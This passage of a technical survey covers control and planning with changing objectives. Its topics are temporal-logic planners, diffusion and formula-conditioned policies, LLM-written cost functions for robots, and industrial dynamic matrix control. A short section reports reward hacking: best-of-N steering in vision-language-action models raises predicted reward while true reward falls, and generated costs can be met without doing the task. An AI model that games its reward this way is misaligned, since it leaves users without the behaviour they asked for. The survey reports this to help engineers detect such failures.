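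Raman and colleagues prevent this by keeping past states and actions in the planning problem as fixed values. The planner chooses only the remaining actions, and the formula keeps its original start time. For a requirement that must hold forever, such as correcting every large error within 5 seconds, they plan over twice the time the inner formula covers and keep a moving record of the past. They prove that the controller satisfies the requirement as long as the solver keeps finding plans, but the proof assumes exact predictions of outside disturbances.

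The controller doesn't need the full history to evaluate a simple formula. It can store the best score so far and the time remaining for "eventually", and the worst score so far for "always".

This memory can cause problems after a violation. In the worked example, x reached 1.1 when the limit was 1, so the score for "always x ≤ 1" can never rise above −0.1. A planner that treats the formula as a hard constraint will find no solution at any later step, while one that maximizes the score may return to 1.1, because that wouldn't lower the score further. The controller should therefore report the violation and continue with a new formula that covers only the remaining time.

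### Deadlines beyond the horizon

To decide whether a plan satisfies a formula, the planner may need to look ahead by the sum of the nested time limits. For the robot that must reach A within 10 seconds and then avoid B for 20, the sum is 30 seconds. Raman and colleagues set the horizon to at least this length. At 50 steps a second, 30 seconds is 1,500 steps, far more than the planners in the earlier sections use.

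A shorter horizon can make the robot miss a deadline it could have met. Suppose the robot must reach A within 10 seconds, A is 8 seconds away, and the planner looks 3 seconds ahead. If the planner ignores the deadline until it falls within the horizon, the robot starts moving after 7 seconds, but it needed to leave within 2 seconds. If the planner imposes the formula as a hard constraint from the start, no 3-second plan satisfies it.

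Maximizing the score works better in this case, because plans that end closer to A score higher. But the score measures straight-line distance, so a wall can still trap the robot. If the time window for reaching A starts after the end of the plan, the planner also has to assume what happens next. STLCG++ lets the user choose how to fill in the missing values. Repeating the last value favours plans that end near A, while filling in a large negative number gives every plan the same score.

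*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides a long formula into parts that cover separate periods. The controller solves one part at a time, with a horizon that shrinks as the end of the period approaches. Terminal constraints keep it from finishing one part in a state that makes the next impossible to satisfy. A learned terminal value could also account for what happens beyond the horizon, but it would need the unfinished part of the formula as an input. Otherwise, it would be out of date as soon as the formula changed.

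### Diffusion planners that accept new formulas

Diffusion planners can generate a long trajectory all at once, so they can plan for a distant deadline without searching over every step. *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) guides a trained diffusion model with formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no clock times, so it can express "avoid the kitchen until you are clean" but cannot directly express "within ten seconds".

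One version of LTLDoG uses guidance, as Diffuser does, but replaces the reward with a smoothed score for the formula, computed on an estimate of the finished trajectory. The other version, for predicates without usable gradients, trains a network to predict the score from the noisy trajectory and the formula. It can handle new formulas only if they follow the same template as those in training. Both versions can combine pieces of recorded paths in new ways, and Feng and colleagues used the resulting plans on a real four-legged robot.

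Guidance doesn't guarantee that a plan satisfies the formula. Kapoor and colleagues used STLCG++ to guide a diffusion model towards staying in two regions, and generated 128 trajectories for each of two formulas. Of the trajectories for an "until" formula, 52% satisfied it, compared with 62.5% for a formula that gave a time window for visiting one region. These rates may be good enough if the planner can check many samples and execute one that passes.

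In *TeLoGraF*, Meng and Fan (2025) train a planner that takes the formula as an input. They generated 200,000 STL formulas for five simulated environments and used existing solvers and controllers to produce two example trajectories per formula. One network encodes the formula as a graph of its operators and predicates, and another generates the trajectory by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that often needs fewer steps. Training takes 6 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. The planner then accepts new formulas without further training.

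For each test formula, TeLoGraF generates 1,024 trajectories and keeps the one with the highest robustness score. In the car-like robot environment, the chosen trajectories satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of new ones, so for more than half of the new formulas, none of the 1,024 trajectories satisfied the formula. The new formulas came from the same four templates as the training formulas, so this was a fairly mild test of generalization.

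The templates differed in difficulty:

- Reaching one goal while avoiding obstacles usually worked well.
- Choosing among several goals, visiting goals in a fixed order and visiting some goals before others had fairly low success rates for the car, a simpler moving robot and a robot arm.
- Success rates were highest in two mazes, possibly because the fixed walls left fewer kinds of path to learn.

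Success also fell when Meng and Fan repeated parts of a formula without changing its meaning, for example by turning "A and B" into "A and B and B". It fell further as they added more copies, though less with the graph encoding than with networks that read the formula as a sequence. An engineer can reduce this risk by removing redundant parts before giving the formula to the planner.

TeLoGraF's main advantage is speed. Reducing generation steps from 100 to 10 cut computing time to a tenth with little effect on success. On the simulated arm, this faster version was about 124 times as fast as gradient optimization and 61 times as fast as the cross-entropy method, with a higher success rate than either. It also did better than Meng and Fan's adaptations of LTLDoG and another guided planner. A version with diffusion instead of flow matching had the highest success rate in four of the five environments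 but took longer.

The controller can use the exact score to detect when all the samples have failed, then switch to a slower solver. Meng and Fan suggest refining the generated trajectories with classical methods and recommend a safety filter or backup policy for real robots. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) extends this kind of planning to several robots at once.

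### Policies that take a formula as input

A policy can also follow new formulas without generating whole trajectories. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy to pursue short-term goals in a given order, then uses the structure of the linear temporal logic formula to choose the goals.

The method first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of states that tracks progress towards satisfying it. For "reach blue, then green", the automaton changes state when the robot reaches blue and again when it then reaches green. The controller uses the current state instead of storing the robot's whole history, and an engineer doesn't have to add flags by hand.

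DeepLTL then lists the routes through the automaton that satisfy the formula. Each route becomes a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid on the way. DeepLTL trains the policy on many such sequences and learns a value function for them. Given a new formula, DeepLTL picks the sequence with the highest value from the current position. The policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and then DeepLTL chooses again.

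Considering the whole sequence can prevent shortsighted choices. If the robot must visit blue and then green, the nearest blue region may be a poor choice if it is far from any green one. If the robot may visit either green or yellow but must avoid blue, the value function can assign a higher value to yellow when the route to green passes close to blue. DeepLTL also handles tasks that never end, such as alternating between two regions forever, which a planner with a fixed horizon can't fully represent. Jackermeier and Abate report that DeepLTL satisfied formulas more often and more efficiently than earlier formula-conditioned policies.

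DeepLTL's policy was trained to reach and avoid a fixed set of conditions, such as coloured regions, so it needs more training to handle a formula that includes a new kind of condition. DeepLTL also doesn't guarantee that the policy will satisfy the formula. Its training objective favours fast completion, which can slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula.

Deadlines are awkward for DeepLTL as well. LTL can count steps with its "next" operator, but at 50 steps a second, "within ten seconds" spans 500 steps, and the automaton would need hundreds of states to count them. DeepLTL is better suited to requirements about order, while a planner that uses STL can take a new deadline as a number in the formula.

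## Turning an instruction in plain language into a cost function

An operator who can't write a cost function or a temporal logic formula can describe the task in a sentence and have a large language model (LLM) write the cost function. The planner then optimizes it with the same dynamics model and search it would use for any other cost function. However, the LLM may write a cost function that runs without errors but rewards the wrong behaviour.

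### One instruction from sentence to movement

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built an early system of this kind, known as L2R, with GPT-4 as its LLM. One test instruction told a simulated four-legged robot to stand upright on its back feet like a human. L2R turns such a sentence into movement in four steps:

1. GPT-4 describes the motion by filling in a template with blanks for the torso's height, tilt and speed and the positions of the feet. The prompt gives the torso height as about 0.3 m on four feet and 0.65 m on two. A correct description therefore sets a height of 0.65 m and an upward tilt of 90 degrees.
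2. With a different prompt, GPT-4 turns the description into code that sets the targets of ready-made cost terms. The description uses degrees and the code uses radians, so 90 has to become π/2.
3. A planner called MuJoCo MPC searches for the actions that best meet these targets. Its dynamics model is a physics simulator, not a learned network.
4. The user watches the simulated robot and types a correction, which goes back to step 1.

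The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where ψ_i is the target for term i, r_i is the distance from that target, n_i squares it, and w_i is the weight. With the default weights, the terms for torso height h and tilt θ add up to a cost of (h − 0.65)² + 0.6(θ − π/2)². When the robot stands on four feet, height contributes 0.12 and tilt 1.48, and standing upright brings both to zero. The code contains no joint movements, because the planner finds those.

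The user then taught the robot to moonwalk in three more messages. The user first said that the front paws didn't need a particular height, then asked for a moonwalk, and finally explained that a moonwalking robot walks backwards while its feet swing as if it were walking forwards, and set a speed of 0.5 m/s. In the code, the torso's speed and the swing of the feet therefore need opposite signs. None of these corrections required training.

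Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with a robot arm that has a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten programs, and the planner ran each one 50 times. L2R could handle 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the baseline, Code-as-Policies. Code-as-Policies also used GPT-4, but to write programs that call ready-made movements such as walking or closing the hand. It did well when a task resembled one of those movements and poorly when the task needed a new one.

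### Values spread over space

L2R's users can only ask for what its ready-made terms can express. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 more freedom by letting it write the cost as a map of the space around the robot. Given "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", GPT-4 writes code that calls an object detector and fills 3D grids with 100 cells along each side. Cells near the drawer handle attract the hand, and cells near the vase repel it. Other grids set the hand's speed and rotation and the gripper's state.

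The planner adds up the values along each path, counting attraction twice as much as avoidance. The robot moves to the first point of the best path, and the planner replans five times a second. Replanning doesn't have to wait for GPT-4, because it reruns the same code on new camera images. If someone moves the vase, the penalty moves with it, but the warning about the vase is a penalty and not a hard limit.

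On five real tasks with ten attempts each, VoxPoser succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 24% for an LLM that called ready-made movements. When the researchers disturbed the objects, the rates were 70% and 0%. But a suitable cost function wasn't enough for tasks with complicated contact. VoxPoser opened a simulated door in 6.7% of attempts at first, and in 88.3% after the robot learned a dynamics model from about 2.4 minutes of practice.

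### Constraints between points on objects

Pouring tea requires a particular relation between the spout and the cup, which is awkward to express as a map. In a system by several of the same researchers, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, vision models mark numbered points on a camera image, and GPT-4o writes constraints between them. For example, this constraint would keep the spout within 1 cm of a point 10 cm above the cup:

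$$f(k)=\left\lVert k_{\text{spout}}-k_{\text{cup}}-(0,0,0.1)\right\rVert-0.01\le 0$$

GPT-4o divides the task into stages, such as grasping, aligning and pouring. Each stage has constraints that must hold at its end and others that must hold throughout, such as keeping the teapot upright. The solver takes about a second to find its first solution and then updates it about ten times a second. If the cup slips out of the gripper, the robot returns to an earlier stage.

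ReKep tested the same seven tasks with constraints written by people and with generated ones, which helps separate errors in the constraints from other errors. The robot succeeded in 68.6% of attempts with the human-written constraints and 44.3% with the generated ones. VoxPoser succeeded in 10% on these tasks, so its earlier 88% is weak evidence of how it performs on harder ones. The generated constraints sometimes referred to the wrong points, but the largest source of failures was losing track of points when something blocked the camera's view.

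### An objective and constraints for an MPC solver

Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, had GPT-4 write both the objective and the hard constraints of an MPC problem. One call to GPT-4 divides the instruction into subtasks, and another writes the mathematics for each. For "move on top of the blue cube avoiding collisions with red and green cubes", they give

$$\min\ \lVert p-p_{\text{blue}}+(0,0,d)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{d}{2}-\lVert p-p_{\text{red}}\rVert\le 0$$

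and the same constraint for the green cube. Here p is the gripper's position and d is the length of a cube's side. Engineers supply the motion model, a constraint that keeps the gripper above the table, and a speed limit, which apply to every instruction.

The table gives success rates over 50 simulated runs per task:

| Task | NARRATE | NARRATE without generated constraints | Code-as-Policies | VoxPoser |
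|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 92% | 50% | 98% | 26% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 58% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Build a pyramid | 76% | 32% | 16% | 16% |
| Clean a pan | 62% | 64% | 22% | 48% |
| Move a wet sponge without dripping | 68% | 64% | 4% | 6% |
| Put a pan on the stove and a steak in it | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The constraints made the most difference where collisions were likely. In the stacking task, they cut collisions from 48% of runs to 2%. In the steak task, two robot arms carried the pan by its handles, and a constraint kept their grippers a fixed distance apart. Most of the remaining failures happened because the task was divided poorly into subtasks, and the success rate rose when a person corrected the division or wrote it themselves.

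GPT-4 needed examples written by experts to produce these problems. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) builds on NARRATE but learns the objectives and constraints from demonstrations, so its users don't need a control engineer to write the examples.

*M³P-R1* (2026) trains an LLM to write mixed-integer programs, which some planners also use for signal temporal logic. The training rewards programs that a solver can verify. The system succeeded on 91.7% of tasks with one mode of motion and 80.9% of tasks that combine several, compared with about 65% and 40% for GPT-5.2 with prompting alone. On real robots it succeeded 87.5% of the time, but it doesn't yet handle moving obstacles or constraints that change over time.

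### Translation into temporal logic

An LLM can also translate an instruction about order or timing into a formula for a planner. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) traces such translators from hand-written rules and grammars to LLMs, which are now the most common approach.

Translation involves finding the logical structure of the sentence and connecting its words to the robot's surroundings. For "visit the loading bay, then stay out of the corridor", the translator has to get the order right and identify the regions the two names refer to. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems handled the structure accurately but struggled to connect it to a particular environment. Older benchmarks tested only the structure, so near-perfect scores on them were misleading.

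*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested both parts together. Its system produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas had the intended meaning. The best general-purpose LLM tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, reached 15.4% on intended meaning, though newer models may do better. Of the system's formulas, 86.2% passed automatic checks for syntax, contradictions and triviality, so at least 58% passed every check but did not have the intended meaning.

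According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most earlier work on translation used logics without the physical units and numerical thresholds that signal temporal logic needs.

### When every correction needs a training run

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) also used GPT-4 to write rewards, but for training policies. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one, measures how well the policy does the task, and gives GPT-4 a summary of the best result so it can write 16 more. Five independent searches of five rounds each can take up to 400 training runs for one task.

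Eureka's rewards led to better policies than expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. They also did better than L2R-style rewards, especially for complex robot hands, because Eureka let GPT-4 write any formula instead of filling in ready-made terms. This comparison trained policies with both kinds of reward, so it doesn't show how L2R's planner would have performed.

Users can correct Eureka in plain language too. Ma and colleagues used written feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run more stably, and most of 20 people preferred the result even though it ran a little more slowly. But each correction takes at least one new training run, or 16 with a full batch of candidates. With L2R, a correction takes two LLM calls, and the planner then uses the new cost function immediately.

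| System | What the LLM writes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| L2R | Targets for cost terms, and which terms to use | The terms, simulator and planner |
| VoxPoser | Code that fills the 3D grids | Balance between attraction and avoidance, and the planner |
| ReKep | Stages and constraints between points | Costs for collisions and reach, the motion model and the solver |
| NARRATE | Objective and constraints | Motion model, table constraint, speed limit and solver |
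| Logic translators | A formula | The planner or solver that uses it |
| Eureka | A complete reward function | Training algorithm and measure of success |

### Changing the cost while the robot moves

An LLM is usually too slow to run at every planning step. *CoRAL* (2026) therefore runs three loops at different speeds. The LLM revises the cost function about once a second, an MPPI planner uses the latest version ten times a second, and a joint controller runs 1,000 times a second.

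*Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) gives the LLM much less freedom, letting it change only the cost weights and speed bounds of an existing MPC controller, within an allowed set. When an instruction arrives, the controller freezes the robot's actuators until it has applied the update. This prevents the robot from acting on a partial update, but it suits only machines that can safely pause.

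### Language goals in learned world models

The planners in L2R and NARRATE use simple or simulated physics, but a planner with a learned world model may have no variable for the cup or the drawer that the LLM could use in a formula. The planner can instead use a learned representation to compare its predictions with the instruction.

*Grounded World Model* (2026) turns an instruction into a cost function by measuring the cosine similarity between a vector for the predicted outcome and a vector for the instruction. The world model needs no language labels in training and has no information about the task. LAGO, from *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), predicts a series of subgoals from the instruction and plans towards them. In each environment, it learns to predict these subgoals from thousands of demonstrations with written descriptions.

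LAGO's success rate was 44.4% higher than that of planners that used separate vision-language models as rewards in one test environment, and 6.6% higher in another, even though those planners had the advantage of exact dynamics. LAGO takes 11 milliseconds to score an observation, while one large reward model takes 451. Scoring 100 plans one after another would take 1.1 seconds with LAGO and 45 seconds with that model.

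The disadvantage of both methods is that the cost is a distance between vectors, so a user can't read it or correct a single number in it.

### Safety limits from speech

A spoken instruction can also add a constraint to a robot's existing task. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a user can tell a moving robot to "move slowly near the crib" or not to go under tables. An LLM turns the sentence into settings for a safety filter, and a perception system locates the crib or tables. The filter keeps its basic rules against collisions.

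The learned filter by Tabbara and colleagues takes the plain-language instruction itself as input. It performs about as well as filters trained for a single constraint, but it handles only the types of constraint it was trained on. Explicit settings are easier to inspect, but they also cover only the types of limit that the designers included.

### How generated costs go wrong

Wrong units can make one term overwhelm the others. If the standing robot's code used 90 instead of π/2 as the target tilt, and the software didn't treat equivalent angles as equal, the tilt term would still cost about 4,700 when the robot was upright. The height term, which is at most 0.12, would hardly matter. The robot would keep tipping backwards, and its cost would never get close to zero.

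A wrong sign in a cost function usually produces the opposite movement. NARRATE's published formula for the blue cube seems to contain such an error. Its minimum is at p = p_blue − (0,0,d), one cube length below the blue cube's centre instead of above it. A robot using the formula as printed would push down on the cube. The error may be only a misprint, since the system stacked cubes successfully in 92% of runs.

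Generated costs can also leave out requirements that people take for granted. When Yu and colleagues removed the step that describes the motion, GPT-4 often rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand toward the handle. The cost then does not guide the hand to the drawer unless one of the planner's candidates happens to move the drawer. NARRATE's minimum distance of d/2 from the red cube similarly leaves no room for a cube in the gripper, since two cubes side by side have centres d apart.

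Terms can also cancel each other. Suppose an apple and a drawer handle are 40 cm apart, and the code penalizes the hand's squared distance to each with equal weight. The total cost is lowest halfway between them, so the hand stops 20 cm from each and does neither job, with both terms still high.

Sometimes the robot achieves a low cost without doing what the user wanted. NARRATE's pan-cleaning test counted a run as successful if the sponge kept moving while touching the pan, whether or not the pan got clean. Unexpected solutions can also be good. In the wet-sponge task, the robots could hold the pan under the sponge or put the sponge in the pan, and NARRATE accepted both.

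A larger search can exploit errors in a score, just as it can exploit errors in a model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a pan-placing task with noisy scores. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The task was chosen because it showed the effect clearly. Across all 60 test cases, more candidates helped when the scores were perfect.

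A correction can introduce an error by removing a term that still matters. In another L2R example, the user told the robot to open a drawer, put an apple inside while keeping the drawer open, then release the apple and move its hand away. The code for the last instruction cleared all the earlier terms and set only a new position for the hand, so no term rewarded keeping the drawer open. That did no harm here, but the same reset could remove an earlier term for avoiding a vase.

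### Checks before the robot moves

Ordinary software can test a generated cost on a few states where the right answer is known. For the standing robot, the cost should be close to zero when it is upright and higher when it is on four feet. If the target tilt had the wrong sign, the cost would be 5.92 upright and 1.60 on four feet, so comparing the two would reveal the error. The comparison would miss the confusion between degrees and radians, because the upright cost would still be slightly lower, but checking that the upright cost is close to zero would detect it.

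A simulation then shows the user what the planner does with the cost. Displaying each term separately helps, because terms can cancel in the total. The simulation must also be realistic. L2R's planner found fast movements that worked in simulation but that the real arm couldn't perform, so before using the real arm, Yu and colleagues added a term to discourage such movements.

The user should also see the cost in words, such as "torso height 0.65 m, tilt 90 degrees upwards". L2R already produces a description like this, but before writing the code, so the description can't reveal a mistake in the code. It is safer for ordinary software to generate the words from the final code and list what has changed since the previous instruction. For a temporal logic formula, example paths that satisfy or violate it may be easier to judge than a paraphrase.

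Finally, engineers can put limits where the LLM can't change them, as NARRATE does with its table constraint and speed limit. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) restricts the LLM further by letting it choose only objects and bounded settings for ready-made skills. Software checks each request, and the LLM never sets positions or paths itself. This prevents many dangerous errors, but it also means the system can't carry out many useful instructions.

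Fixed limits can't show that the generated part of the cost is right. Ismail and colleagues say they can't guarantee safe execution because nothing verifies the constraints GPT-4 writes. A generated constraint may also conflict with a fixed limit and leave the planner without a solution. The controller should then keep the fixed limit, use its normal fallback and tell the user which part of the instruction it can't carry out.

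## How plant operators change setpoints and limits in industrial MPC

Refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1970s, and their operators change its objective while the plant is running. An operator might lower a pressure limit because a compressor is performing poorly, or raise a temperature setpoint (the target value for a controlled quantity). The controller uses the new value the next time it plans, often within a minute. Most of these controllers use linear models fitted to data from plant tests. They are much simpler than planners with neural networks, but they have the longest practical record of changing objectives without retraining.

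### Dynamic matrix control

Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed dynamic matrix control (DMC) as a doctoral project in 1969. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reprints his proposal and a letter about the first test. In 1973, a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He was managing its catalytic cracking department and could experiment without permission, so he wrote the program there. According to an account quoted by Control Global, a disturbance lowered a furnace's outlet temperature by 2 to 3 degrees under the new controller, compared with the usual 25 to 30 under PID control. PID control is a simple feedback rule that adjusts one valve to correct one measurement. Cutler and his colleague Brian Ramaker presented DMC in 1979.

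DMC adjusts manipulated variables, such as valve positions, to keep controlled variables, such as temperatures and pressures, at their setpoints or within limits. Its model is a table of step responses, which record how each controlled variable moves after a single step in each manipulated variable. For example, opening a valve by 1% of its range might raise a temperature as follows:

| Minutes after the step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
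|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise | 0.8 °C | 1.4 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.0 °C |

Because the model is linear, the controller can scale these responses and add them together. If the process starts from a steady state, the predicted temperature after j minutes is

$$y_j = y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} s_i\,\Delta u_{j-i}$$

where s_i is the step response after i minutes and Δu is the valve's change of position at each minute. Suppose the valve closes by 1% now and by another 0.6% a minute later. After two minutes, the first move has lowered the temperature by 1.4 °C and the second by 0.48 °C, for a total of 1.88 °C. After five minutes, the total is 3.2 °C.

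Engineers measure these responses on the real plant. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes tests that run day and night for 5 to 15 days, with 8 to 15 steps in each manipulated variable. A full response typically needs 30 to 120 coefficients. During operation, most controllers compare each prediction with the measurement and add the difference to all later predictions, which corrects a constant error.

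The controller then chooses the moves that minimize the squared distance from the targets plus a move suppression penalty, which is the squared size of each move times a weight. Closing the valve by 1.6% at once gives a penalty of 2.56 times the weight, while two moves of 0.8% give half that. A larger weight therefore leads to smaller moves and a slower approach to the targets.

### Choosing targets before moves

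An industrial MPC controller usually solves two problems in each cycle. A steady-state optimizer first calculates where the plant should settle, using only the final values of the step responses. A dynamic controller then plans the moves that take it there. Qin and Badgwell found that almost all the products they surveyed repeat the steady-state calculation every cycle, because a disturbance or an operator's change can change the best targets at any time.

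This design avoids a stale value function. The horizon is generally long enough to cover the full effect of the planned moves. DMC-plus, a commercial successor to DMC, also penalizes plans whose final valve positions differ from the targets, and this penalty acts roughly like a terminal value. When an operator changes a limit, the optimizer recalculates the targets, so the penalty changes too.

The targets can come from economic optimization as well as from the operator. Cutler had already proposed moving valves according to profit instead of error. In a typical plant, a site-wide optimizer runs about once a day and a local one about once an hour, and they pass their results to the MPC controller. The MPC controller runs about once a minute and sends setpoints to PID loops that run every second.

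Qin and Badgwell report that Richalet and colleagues, who developed another early form of MPC, argued that steadier control earns little by itself. It makes money by letting the plant run closer to its limits. If pressure swings up to 0.4 bar above and below its target, the target has to stay 0.4 bar below the limit. Halving the swings allows the target to rise by 0.2 bar, which may increase production.

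If the target optimizer has a linear objective, the best targets lie at a corner of the allowed region, so measurement noise or a small change in a limit can make them jump to another corner. A quadratic objective reduces this jumping because its best point doesn't have to be at a corner.

### What operators can change

Plants differ in the details, but a typical division of responsibility is:

| Setting | Usually changed by | What it affects |
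|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | Operator | Where controlled variables should settle |
| High and low limits | Operator | The range available to the optimizer |
| Variables in or out of service | Operator | Which valves the controller can use and which measurements it controls |
| Step-response model | Engineer | Predictions, and therefore every plan |
| Weights and move suppression | Engineer | The balance between objectives, and the speed of response |
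| Ranks of limits | Engineer | Which limit gives way when the controller can't meet them all |

The operator's settings have physical units and a direct meaning, so they are easier to choose than the engineer's settings, such as move weights. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) shows five responses of a simple controller with move weights from 0.1 to 1,000. Each tenfold change in the weight visibly changes the response, and controllers with many variables have many such weights.

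Taking a variable out of service changes the problem more than moving a limit does. If an operator disables a valve, the controller treats its position as a disturbance that it can measure but not change. If a valve is fully open, the controller can only close it. When a measurement fails, DMC-plus uses the model's prediction instead, but if an engineer has marked the variable as critical, the controller switches itself off.

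### Lowering a pressure limit

Suppose that opening a valve by 1% raises the temperature by 2 °C and the pressure by 0.5 bar once the process settles. The temperature is 180 °C and the pressure is 11.8 bar. If the operator lowers the pressure limit to 11 bar, the pressure has to fall by 0.8 bar. The valve must close by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6%, which lowers the temperature by 3.2 °C to 176.8 °C.

If the temperature also has a lower limit of 178 °C, no valve position satisfies both limits. Closing by 1% brings the temperature to its limit but leaves the pressure at 11.3 bar. The ranks decide what happens:

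| Ranking | Valve closes by | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit first | 1.6% | 11.0 bar | 176.8 °C, 1.2 °C too low |
| Temperature limit first | 1.0% | 11.3 bar, 0.3 bar too high | 178.0 °C |
| Same rank | 1.3% | 11.15 bar, 0.15 bar too high | 177.4 °C, 0.6 °C too low |

The last row assumes that the optimizer squares the violations and penalizes a 1 bar violation as much as a 4 °C violation. Ordinary soft constraints work this way, and they spread the violation over both limits. Qin and Badgwell explain that plant engineers found this unsatisfactory because some limits matter much more than others and it was hard to find a consistent set of weights for large problems. Several companies therefore added a way to rank the limits.

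DMC-plus solves a separate optimization problem for each rank, starting with the highest, and holds the results fixed while it optimizes the next rank. A lower-ranked objective can therefore never worsen a higher-ranked one, whatever their weights. Valve limits are always hard constraints because a valve can't open beyond 100%.

According to Skogestad and Adams, commercial software still finds a feasible steady state by giving up the less important setpoints first. They say academic researchers were still largely unaware of this two-step approach in 2025. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Di Cairano and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader consensus that control researchers and practitioners have too little contact with each other.

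A second manipulated variable can remove the conflict. Suppose each 1% opening of a heater's steam valve adds 1.5 °C without affecting the pressure. The controller can then close the first valve by 1.6%, open the steam valve by 0.8% and reach exactly 11 bar and 178 °C. If another operator later takes the steam valve out of service, the two limits conflict again, even though neither has changed.

The software could use the same calculation to show the operator the effects of a new limit before accepting it. In this case, it could report that a pressure limit of 11 bar will push the temperature below its lower limit, and that 11.3 bar is the lowest pressure limit that avoids this.

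### MPC for tracking

MPC designs that mathematically guarantee feasibility and stability usually require each plan to end at the setpoint or in a terminal set around it. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) explains that changing the setpoint can remove these guarantees.

For example, a controller plans three steps ahead for a cart that starts at position 0 and can move up to 0.5 per step, so the cart can reach at most 1.5 by the end of a plan. If each plan must end at the setpoint and the operator changes the setpoint from 0 to 5, the solver has no feasible solution.

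MPC for tracking, which Limon and colleagues published for linear systems in 2008, adds an artificial reference to the plan. This is a steady state that the controller chooses for itself. In a simple version, with weights left out, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1},\,x_s,\,u_s}\ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\left(\lVert x_k-x_s\rVert^2+\lVert u_k-u_s\rVert^2\right)+V_o(x_s,x_r)$$

$$\text{subject to the model, the limits,}\quad x_s=f(x_s,u_s),\quad x_H=x_s$$

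Here x_r is the operator's setpoint, x_s is the artificial reference, u_s is the action that holds the system at x_s, and V_o is an offset cost that grows with the distance between x_s and x_r. The sum pulls the plan towards the artificial reference, and the offset cost pulls that reference towards the setpoint.

With a large offset cost, the cart first plans to stop at 1.5. After one step it is at 0.5 and can plan to stop at 2. After seven steps it is at 3.5 and can plan to stop at the real setpoint of 5. If the rail ended at 4, the artificial reference would stop at 4 and the cart would settle there, as close to the setpoint as it could get.

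*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) explains that changing the setpoint can't make a feasible problem infeasible, because the setpoint appears only in the offset cost and not in the constraints. *Recent advancements on MPC for tracking* (2024) states the recursive feasibility guarantee for an exact model. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024) lists later versions of the method for nonlinear systems, uncertain models and variables that only have to stay within a zone.

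However, the guarantee doesn't cover new limits, because they change the constraints. The controller would still need ranks or another fallback for those.

The artificial reference has much the same purpose as the targets from an industrial steady-state optimizer, but the controller chooses it together with the moves. Qin and Badgwell point out that an optimizer that chooses the targets separately can pick one that the plant can't reach because of a limit on the way there. DMC-plus switches itself off if its plan ends too far from the targets. MPC for tracking chooses only references that its current plan can reach.

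### Adoption and benefits

Vendors surveyed by Qin and Badgwell in mid-1999 reported 4,542 applications of linear MPC and 93 of nonlinear MPC, more than twice the total of five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of the linear applications that the vendors classified by industry. The largest controller had 603 controlled variables and 283 manipulated ones.

These numbers are only a rough measure of how widely companies used MPC. Vendors decided what to count as one application, so a controller for a whole plant and an engine controller installed in thousands of cars could each count once. The survey also left out systems that companies built for themselves.

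In a later survey, the International Federation of Automatic Control asked members of its industry committee to rate the impact of different technologies (IFAC, 2019). Of those surveyed, 91% rated the current impact of PID control as high (IFAC, 2018). MPC in process plants usually works through PID loops, so its growth doesn't necessarily make them less important.

Early reported financial benefits were modest. Richalet and colleagues reported a gain of $150,000 a year from a refinery column, where the controller increased the flow of a light product, and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in a PVC plant. The costs of the original tests and the software would have to be subtracted from these figures.

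These plants respond slowly enough that computation time is rarely an obstacle. In a 2010 letter reprinted by Skogestad and Adams, Cutler described an ammonia plant controller with 41 manipulated and 160 controlled variables. It ran every 10 seconds and took less than half a second each time.

### Why controllers end up switched off

Operators can override MPC, and may when they don't understand its actions. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper dryer, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off their setpoints, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. With separate PID loops, the first moisture reading returns to its setpoint while the second stays away from its own. MPC moves the first reading away from its setpoint because this brings the second closer to its setpoint. An operator used to separate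 loops may think the controller has overreacted.

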